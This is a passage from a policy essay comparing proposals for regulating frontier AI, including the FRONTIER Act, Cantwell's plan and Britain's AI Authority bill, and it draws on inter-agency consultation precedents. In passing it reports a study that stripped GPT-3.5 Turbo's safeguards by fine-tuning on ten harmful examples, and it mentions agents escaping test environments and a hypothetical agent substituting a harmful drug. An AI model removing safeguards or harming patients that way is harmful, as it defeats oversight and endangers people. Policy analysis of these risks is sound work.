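A verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in court. A developer that disobeyed an order could face a penalty of up to $10 million a day.

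No existing American law gives anyone such a clear power over an internal model. But the Secretary could use it only against an imminent danger of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face did far less damage than that, so to suspend the models, Commerce would have had to find that they might soon cause something much worse.

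The bill would also protect developers by making an emergency order the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would make it harder for Commerce to repeat its improvised use of export law against Anthropic.

In August, Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, wanted to add rules on containing models after the Hugging Face incident and pressed for a committee vote in September (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). The bill has moved slowly. It went to two House committees the day it was introduced (LegiScan, 2026, *FRONTIER Act*). On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of an updated version, with the full text still to come, according to Targeted News Service.

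Trahan's update would create an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department that could order developers to correct problems. This would improve on the July version, which lets the government fine a developer or, in an extreme case, suspend a model, but gives it little power to require a fix before a weakness becomes an emergency.

The update also answers a complaint about the first bill. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* objects that the Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary without a Senate vote, and that the bill does not mention CAISI. A separate draft from the House Science Committee (2026) would give Commerce a permanent testing centre by law. Congress would need to connect that centre to the Under Secretary, who could otherwise have authority without access to the centre's experts.

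### Private verifiers or government testers?

Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls the FRONTIER Act the most promising proposal so far. In *The FRONTIER Act is Congress's best*, he praises it for licensing verifiers instead of writing technical standards into law. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* adds that paying CAISI to run the tests would not be enough, because adequate tests do not exist yet. The best independent work comes from a few small groups, such as METR and Apollo Research, which depend on whatever access developers grant them. A legal requirement to hire verifiers would bring money and people to this work.

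However, the developers would pay the verifiers. If five companies hired three verifiers, each verifier would have one or two clients, and losing one could cost it half its income or more. Credit-rating agencies had far more clients and still had reason to please them. The bill requires the Government Accountability Office to report every year on the verifiers' independence, which may expose the problem but would not remove it.

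Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The path for federal frontier AI governance* also notes that no independent private market for this work exists yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews a similar plan from OpenAI for annual private audits and a stronger CAISI. The paper argues that because there are only about five leading developers, government assessors might be quicker to set up and more independent. Private verifiers make more sense when there are hundreds of companies to examine, since their main advantage with only a handful is that they can pay more.

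### Other plans in Congress

Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, has proposed that NIST write standards for catastrophic risks, including agents that escape from test environments. Under her plan, described in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), a developer could not release a covered model until an independent audit had confirmed that it met the standards. She has separately argued, in the committee's *Cantwell Says It's Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*, that federal agencies and the national laboratories should lead the testing.

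This is a stronger check on release than the FRONTIER Act, which does not require anyone's consent beforehand. But NIST is not a regulator. Its standards are mostly voluntary, and giving it inspectors and the power to impose penalties would make it a different kind of institution. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* instead proposes that NIST or a similar body set standards, approved auditors check models and another government body issue licences.

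House Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on the same day as Trahan's update. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes a bill with compulsory safety frameworks, incident reports, outside checks, fines and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. The sponsors were still asking for advice on the text.

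The SAFE AI Act differs most from the FRONTIER Act on state laws. The SAFE AI Act would set a minimum that states could exceed. The July FRONTIER bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. This provision is aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws. States could still regulate how people use AI, and state attorneys general could still choose to receive the federal reports and enforce the penalties.

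In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI weighed this trade-off when assessing an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act. He called the draft the best federal safety framework anyone had proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws. The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of that draft, is limited to three areas. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues instead that a federal law must replace state rules because a patchwork is expensive and confusing. A single set of rules would certainly be simpler for companies, but it would weaken the protection that comes from having state regulators whom the President cannot dismiss.

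Two other plans would rely on security agencies or the laboratories that look after nuclear weapons. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 proposal by the senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal for compulsory testing before release, run by a programme in the Department of Energy. The bill, whose text is on Congress.wiki, would require the department to use the test results to design a permanent system, possibly with licences. Learning from tests before choosing a regulator is sensible, although Thomas doubts that the department has the habits of a regulator.

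*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that several agencies agree on hazard levels for AI within six months, like the biosafety levels for laboratories. Federal examiners would then work inside the leading companies, as the NRC's resident inspectors do at reactors. The plan does not name the agency that would employ them, which matters because an examiner's independence depends heavily on who controls their job.

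| Design | Who runs it | Who pays | Strongest power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunstein's commission | Five commissioners | Possibly AI companies | Emergency orders; possibly licences |
| ControlAI's agency | Commissioners from both parties | Companies, through fees | Refuse a licence or order a shutdown |
| Hassabis's standards body | Independent experts under federal supervision | Industry | Tests before release, later compulsory |
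| Thomas's industry body | Board with an independent majority; Commerce supervises | Buyers of computing power | Tests before use; supervisor can suspend a model |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | An Under Secretary of Commerce | Developers pay auditors and verifiers | Temporary suspension in an emergency |
| Cantwell's plan | NIST writes the standards | Not settled | No release without an audit |

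### Britain's AI Authority bill

Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, has proposed a very different body for Britain. His Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill passed the House of Lords in May 2024 but fell weeks later, when Parliament closed for the general election. He reintroduced it in March 2025. Bills from individual members rarely become law without the government's support, and this one has not become law.

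The bill would create an AI Authority to make existing regulators work together, but sectoral regulators would keep their powers. The Authority would check that each regulator took account of AI, look for gaps between their responsibilities and review whether laws such as those on product safety and privacy still worked. It would also monitor risks across the economy and approve independent auditors.

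This directly addresses blind spots by finally giving somebody the job of finding them, but the Authority could mostly only report gaps rather than close them. The bill does not create a licence for frontier models or a clear power to stop one. Its duties on business are also surprisingly wide, because ministers would have to make rules requiring any business that develops, deploys or uses AI to appoint an AI officer. That could include a small shop with a chatbot. R Street's objection to a regulator for the whole economy applies much more to this bill than to a body for five or ten developers.

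### The case against any new body

Supporters of existing law doubt that a new agency would know enough about medicine, banking or transport. The narrower plans largely avoid this objection because they don't regulate how AI is used. The remaining objection is that governments should first enforce the laws they have, as Neil Chilson urged the Federal Trade Commission to do after the Hugging Face incident. But a government could do that while setting up a new regulator, and the FRONTIER Act expressly keeps general laws in force.

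David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, worries more about speed. Trump postponed his first order on model testing in May after a call from Sacks that morning, Lawfare reports. Sacks reportedly shared the industry's fear that a voluntary review could become licensing, slow American developers and give China the lead. After the Chinese company Moonshot released a strong new model in July, he complained that the United States was "tying itself in knots".

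The fear about licensing has some basis, because Hassabis openly wants a voluntary process to become compulsory. The effect on China is much less clear. A 30-day review would delay each release by at most a month, and by less if it overlaps with the developer's own tests. An open-ended review could cause much longer delays, as NRC applicants have experienced. A fixed deadline would therefore answer much of this objection, though the regulator would need enough staff to meet it.

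A new agency might also arrive too late. Thomas thinks an independent one could take years to set up, though some agencies have opened sooner. The NRC opened about three months after President Ford signed the law creating it, because it took over people and rules from the Atomic Energy Commission. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau needed about a year. An AI agency would probably be slower than the NRC because it would inherit only a small staff from CAISI. But Congress could let it start with incident reports and inspections while it developed its tests.

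Small developers have reason to worry about the cost of complying. Large companies can afford lawyers and auditors, and they help design the forms that everyone else later has to fill in. The analyst Gogia, quoted on longform.social, calls this kind of governance "a moat dressed as maturity". But Scott Franklin, one of the FRONTIER Act's Republican sponsors, says the act applies only to the "handful of companies" with the most powerful models, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The spending thresholds support him, since a company that has spent less than $1 billion on AI development would not have to publish a framework or pay an auditor.

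The risk is greater with an industry body, whose members could write rules that suit their own methods and shut out a rival. To prevent this, Thomas would give the supervisor control of the membership threshold. The Washington Examiner would go further and let the scheme expire after five years unless it had improved security without becoming a cartel. An expiry date would force Congress to look at the evidence. It would also let companies end regulation by persuading Congress to do nothing, and Congress has already let the chemical security programme lapse.

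## How could a specialist body and sectoral regulators share the work?

Most of the narrower plans for a new regulator would leave the uses of AI to existing agencies. A specialist body would oversee frontier models and their developers, while a medicines regulator, for instance, would still decide whether a medical product built on one of those models is safe for patients. The EU already divides the work roughly this way. The main difficulty is getting each regulator to act on what the other knows. The most reliable methods attach legal consequences to the other regulator's opinion, but they take time, and a determined government can still override them.

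### What each side would do

The specialist body would test models before release, inspect developers' security and their internal use of models, and receive incident reports. Sectoral regulators would examine products where people use them, and would deal with the companies that sell them.

The specialist body and the sectoral regulators would often need each other's help. Suppose a hospital reports that an AI tool invents laboratory results. The cause may be in the hospital's own records, which the medicines regulator can inspect, or it may be a fault in the underlying model, which the specialist body could find if it were told about the hospital's report.

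Developers' trade secrets make it harder for a specialist body and sectoral regulators to share the work. The AI Now Institute says a new AI agency might need the power to exchange confidential information with other enforcement agencies. Without that power, the specialist body might know that a model often fails on long medical records but be unable to warn the regulator about to approve a product built on the model.

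In its memo, SCSP instead proposes regulating AI by sector and outcome, with a new authority that helps to identify "high consequence" uses and review individual tools. This would give the specialist body a say in uses as well as models, but also many more cases to handle. SCSP warns that an office inside an existing department could become cumbersome or a rubber stamp if it had to work through the sectoral agencies.

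### Where the line is hard to draw

A hospital can adapt a general model by training it further on its own patient notes, which is called fine-tuning. The result is partly the developer's model and partly the hospital's product. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues largely removed the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data also weakened the safeguards, though less. GPT-3.5 Turbo is now old, but a specialist body that has tested only the original version of a model still can't say whether the adapted version is safe.

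The EU has a numerical rule for such cases. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold would be 10^25, far more computing than a hospital could pay for. The rule sensibly spares hospitals from duties they could not perform. But removing a safeguard takes very little computing, so a dangerous modification could fall well below the threshold.

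AI Now describes another option, a supply-chain approach that gives each organization duties that match its role. For example, a supplier that fine-tunes a model might have to repeat the specialist body's safety tests afterwards, while a hospital that uses the model would only have to report failures.

Agents are harder to assign to a regulator because one agent can work in several sectors in a single task. For example, an agent arranging a patient's discharge from hospital might order medicines, file an insurance claim and send records to a nursing home. If the insurer refuses to pay for the usual drug, the agent might substitute a cheaper one that harms the patient. The insurance regulator may find that the insurer followed its rules, and the medicines regulator may find nothing wrong with either drug. The law could put in charge the regulator that oversees the place where the harm occurred,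 and let it demand the agent's records from every company involved. The specialist body would then check whether the agent makes similar substitutions elsewhere.

### From optional advice to a veto

American agencies share responsibilities all the time. The average law gives powers to almost three executive agencies, according to *When we walk in the White House, we’re joined at the hip*. Freeman and Rossi (2012), in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, argue that merging agencies will not solve the resulting problems, and describe how Congress makes agencies work together instead. It can require one agency to listen to another in increasingly demanding ways:

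- Optional consultation: the EPA "may consult" other agencies about a new pesticide, and may equally decide not to.
- Compulsory consultation: an agency must ask for advice before it acts, but keeps the decision.
- A published answer: the EPA must ask the agriculture and health secretaries about planned pesticide rules. If they reply within 30 days, it must publish their comments and its response.
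- A presumption in favour of the advice: the federal energy regulator must follow other agencies' recommendations on hydropower licences unless they conflict with the law, and must publish findings to justify a refusal.
- Consent: the Interior Department needs the EPA's agreement before it makes rules on coal-mining waste.

Agencies also sign agreements with each other, though courts generally cannot enforce them. In 2005, Congress told the Energy Department to coordinate permits for power lines across federal land. Nine agencies signed an agreement the next year, but applicants still had to go from one agency to the next. In 2009 the agencies tried again, with deadlines, a lead agency for each project and a single set of records. Regulators would need similar terms for an AI agent that falls under more than one of them.

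Closer cooperation can improve decisions. When the EPA and the road safety regulator wrote a joint rule for cars, they pooled data and checked each other's methods, and the road safety regulator used the EPA's research to correct parts of its model. Freeman and Rossi expect coordination to bring substantial benefits in many cases. But Freeman had worked on a number of their examples in the White House, and their article measures few results, so their optimism needs checking against the record of particular laws.

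### The duty to consult on endangered species

The best evidence on compulsory consultation comes from the US Endangered Species Act. A federal agency must make sure that anything it builds, funds or permits will not threaten the survival of a protected species. The Congressional Research Service's *ESA “God Squad” Exemption for Gulf Oil and Gas Activities* (2026) explains that if a project may harm a species, the agency must formally consult the Fish and Wildlife Service or, for marine species, the National Marine Fisheries Service. Until the consultation ends, the agency may not make irreversible commitments that would rule out alternatives. The service it consults then writes an opinion. If the service concludes that the project would threaten a species' survival, it must identify any workable alternative that would not.

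The experts have 135 days to finish unless they agree on an extension, according to testimony published by the House Natural Resources Committee Democrats. The agency formally keeps the decision, but if it ignores the experts' opinion, it risks penalties and a court may overturn the project. The Supreme Court said in 1997 that such an opinion has "a powerful coercive effect".

According to the fisheries service's records of almost 25,000 consultations between 2000 and mid-2017, the experts agreed with 79 percent of the agencies' own assessments. When they disagreed, the agencies had underestimated the harm 71 percent of the time. In 22 consultations, agencies thought a project was unlikely to harm a species, but the experts found that it threatened the species' survival. This comparison assumes that the experts were right, and the figures do not show whether any species recovered. Still,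 they suggest that agencies tend to overlook harm outside their own mission, and that a duty to consult can catch some of their mistakes.

Consultation was also less of an obstacle than critics often claim. Only about a fifth of those cases needed the full formal process, and the fisheries service never stopped a project for lack of an alternative. Malcom and Li (2015), in *Data contradict common perceptions about a controversial provision*, studied the Fish and Wildlife Service's work and rebutted some complaints about the burden. Defenders of Wildlife, a campaign group, reported that the service had stopped none of more than 88,000 projects over seven years. But the group worried that the service had almost stopped finding that projects threatened a species' survival. Agencies may have learned to propose less harmful projects, or the experts may have become reluctant to object.

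Both services also often failed to account for harm they had already authorised. A specialist AI body could make the same mistake by approving a hundred adaptations of a model one at a time because each added only a small risk.

### How the government overrode the duty

In May 2025, the fisheries service issued an opinion to the two offshore bureaus that the Interior Department later merged. It concluded that oil and gas operations in the Gulf of Mexico were likely to threaten the survival of Rice's whale, because ships might hit the animals. The service had estimated that only 51 were left, and it suggested developing technology to prevent collisions. Environmental groups sued because they thought the opinion understated the risks, while Louisiana and the industry sued because they thought it exaggerated them.

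In March 2026, the Secretary of Defense declared that national security required an exemption from the Endangered Species Act for oil and gas activities. The Endangered Species Committee, made up mainly of senior federal officials, granted it unanimously, and members generally said they had no discretion to refuse. The act does not define national security for this purpose, and no administration had used the national security provision before. The Congressional Research Service's *Endangered Species Committee (“God Squad”) Exemption of Oil and Gas Activities* (2026) notes that the exemption covers current leases and new ones issued through 2029. The report also raises the question of whether officials could use the same approach for fishing or water supply.

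The exemption made it harder to tell who was protecting the whales. Nearly three weeks later, the fisheries service still insisted that federal rules protected endangered species in the Gulf (Stevenson, 2026, *What ‘God Squad’ exemption?*). In June, a judge dismissed a challenge to the service's opinion because the exemption had made it moot (Farah, 2026, *Court dismisses lawsuit over Gulf oil and gas analysis*). A challenge to the exemption itself failed in November because the plaintiffs had filed in the wrong court, which left the exemption's legality undecided (*Judge Dismisses Gulf Wildlife Exemption Suit, Citing Appeals-Court Jurisdiction*, 2026).

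The American government already treats frontier models as a national security matter. If an AI law exempted such matters from consultation, officials could avoid consultation most easily for the most dangerous models. Congress could reduce this risk by defining the exemption narrowly and making each use of it expire after a few months.

### Impact statements

The National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in 1970, requires federal agencies to publish a detailed statement before any major action that would significantly affect the environment. Other agencies and the public can comment on a draft. A separate law requires the EPA to review the statement. The EPA cannot stop a project it finds unacceptable, but it can refer the project to a White House council.

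The courts made agencies take the act seriously. In 1971, a federal appeals court ruled that the act "compelled" the Atomic Energy Commission to consider environmental values. The commission's licensing boards had been free to ignore them unless somebody raised the subject. But the Supreme Court said in 1989 that the act prohibits "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action", so an agency can still go ahead with a harmful project after describing the harm properly.

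Impact statements also became very slow. Those completed between 2010 and 2018 took four and a half years on average, partly because agencies wrote long documents to protect themselves in court. In 2023, Congress set a general limit of two years. Even two years would be far too long for frontier AI, since a developer might replace the model several times before the review ended. A short published test report with a few weeks for outside comments would be more useful.

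### An adviser the government must answer

Britain's Climate Change Committee has no power over government departments. Under the Climate Change Act 2008, ministers must set legal limits, called carbon budgets, on the country's emissions over five-year periods. The committee recommends a level for each budget, and ministers who choose a different level must publish their reasons. The committee also reports to Parliament every year on progress, and the government must reply by mid-October.

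Governments led by different parties adopted the recommended level for each of the first six budgets, and the country met the first three. The committee deserves only part of the credit, because the financial crisis, the pandemic and the decline of coal power also cut emissions. It has had less success getting departments to adopt the policies needed for later budgets. In 2024, it found credible plans for only a third of the cuts required to meet the 2030 target. The government had to answer that criticism but did not have to act on it. Campaigners had more effect in the High Court, which ruled in 2022 and 2024 that the government's climate plans did not meet the act's requirements.

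A similar committee for AI could recommend safety tests and make ministers explain publicly why they had rejected any of them. This would be cheap and would not delay releases. But this approach works best for problems that change slowly and are easy to measure, such as emissions. If the committee warned about a model in June, a response from ministers in October would probably come too late.

### Forums and councils

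Britain's competition, data protection, communications and financial conduct regulators cooperate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which the first three founded in 2020. They publish joint work plans, and in 2024 they opened a pilot service to answer companies' questions that involved more than one regulator. The forum cannot compel its members to act. In 2021 a House of Lords committee recommended legal duties to cooperate, but the government kept the arrangement voluntary. The medicines regulator is not a member, so the forum would be of limited use to a hospital adapting a model.

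Cooperation can still help a regulator use the powers it has. The competition and data protection regulators worked together on Google's plan to replace the cookies that track people across websites, and in 2022 the competition regulator accepted commitments from the company. Competition law made those commitments legally binding, and the forum could not have imposed them itself.

American financial regulators have a stronger arrangement. Their heads sit on the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which Congress created in 2010 and which is chaired by the Treasury Secretary. The council can put a large nonbank financial company under Federal Reserve supervision if two-thirds of its voting members, including the Treasury Secretary, agree. It can also recommend stricter rules to a regulator, which must adopt them or explain why not.

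The council chose four companies for supervision in 2013 and 2014. A court overturned the choice of MetLife in 2016, and the council had released the other three by the end of 2018. GE Capital sold much of its business before its release, which suggests that the council's pressure had some effect. The council may also have helped the Securities and Exchange Commission agree on reforms to money market funds. The commission's members were deadlocked in 2012, the council published draft recommendations that November, and the commission adopted reforms in 2014. No statute gives the Super Intelligence Force comparable powers.

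### Which tools bind, and what they cost

| Tool | Does it bind? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Another agency's consent | Yes | Negotiations can drag on, and one agency can block everything |
| Duty to consult | In practice, if courts enforce it | Months of delay in formal cases |
| Impact statement | Binds the procedure, not the decision | Years of paperwork and lawsuits |
| Adviser the government must answer | Only the duty to reply | Little delay, but ministers can reply and do nothing |
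| Voluntary forum or agreement | No | Staff time, and no remedy if a member stops cooperating |
| Council of agency heads | Some decisions, if enough members agree | Slow votes that depend heavily on the chair |

Sharing the work also gives officials someone else to blame. Freeman and Rossi acknowledge this, but they expect formal duties to help, because agencies that have to work together can see when one neglects its job. Shah (2018), in *Congress's Agency Coordination*, is more worried that laws requiring coordination may blur who in the executive branch is accountable. The aid agencies that made everyone responsible for gender equality had a similar problem. An AI law could reduce this problem by naming one regulator to make each decision.

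The effect on regulatory capture depends on how the two regulators coordinate. A company usually has to win over both if they must work closely together, but it needs only one to block new safety rules if each has a veto.

### One dangerous model under three arrangements

Suppose a developer tests a new model two months before its planned release and finds that it can guide a novice through difficult steps in growing a dangerous bacterium. A hospital supplier wants to use the same model to help laboratory staff identify infections, which requires some of the knowledge that makes the model dangerous.

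With only sectoral regulators and no special law on frontier models, the developer may be the only one that knows what a model could teach a terrorist. It decides whether to release the model and with what safeguards. A medicines regulator first hears of the model when a supplier applies to sell a product that uses it to identify infections. The regulator checks whether the product identifies them correctly, but has no reason to ask what the model could teach a terrorist and no power to act on the answer. If the product misses an infection, the supplier answers for the error and the regulator answers for having approved the product. If somebody uses the model to make a weapon, victims may sue the developer, but no regulator is accountable because none had a duty to prevent it.

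If a specialist body is the only regulator, the developer has to report its findings, and the specialist also tests the model. It permits release only with a filter that refuses questions about a list of dangerous bacteria. Because nobody on its staff has worked in a hospital laboratory, it approves the hospital product with the same filter. When a patient later arrives infected with one of the listed bacteria, the product refuses to interpret the sample, and doctors start the right treatment a day late. The specialist made both decisions, so it is clearly responsible for the error.

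In a shared arrangement, the specialist body decides about the model and the medicines regulator decides about the product, but each must consult the other before making a decision that affects the other's field. Suppose the specialist body reports a danger and plans to filter a model's answers about listed bacteria, and the medicines regulator replies that hospital laboratories need to identify those bacteria. The specialist body then keeps the full filter for most users but lets the supplier offer a version with a narrower one, provided that only registered laboratories can log in to it and the supplier records every question.

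Sharing the work need not take much longer. If the specialist's tests take 30 days, the consultation another 30, and the medical review 150, doing them one after another would take 210 days. If the medical review runs at the same time as the other two, the supplier waits 150 days, as it would have anyway. The wait would be longer if the new filter forced the medicines regulator to repeat some of its work. The developer can still release the model to the public on time if it reports the danger immediately.

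The medicines regulator is accountable for approving an AI product that misreads a sample, while the specialist body is accountable for accepting the login controls if a criminal uses a stolen laboratory password to get dangerous instructions from the product.

Responsibility is harder to assign when an error falls between the two regulators. Suppose the supplier later lets laboratory staff log in from home. The medicines regulator treats this as a minor update and does not consult the specialist, and the criminal gets in through a home computer. The Endangered Species Act has a similar weakness, because an agency can skip consultation if it decides for itself that a project will not affect a species. An AI law could list changes that always require consultation and let the specialist demand it in other cases. If both regulators also had to record their reasons, investigators could find out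 who had judged the change minor.

The two regulators may also disagree. The specialist should probably make the final decision on the risk of a weapon, which could kill many people outside the hospital, and the medicines regulator should make it on patient safety. In an emergency, the specialist may have to restrict the model before it can consult anyone. It should then have to consult the medicines regulator within days, so that hospitals do not go without a product they need for longer than necessary.
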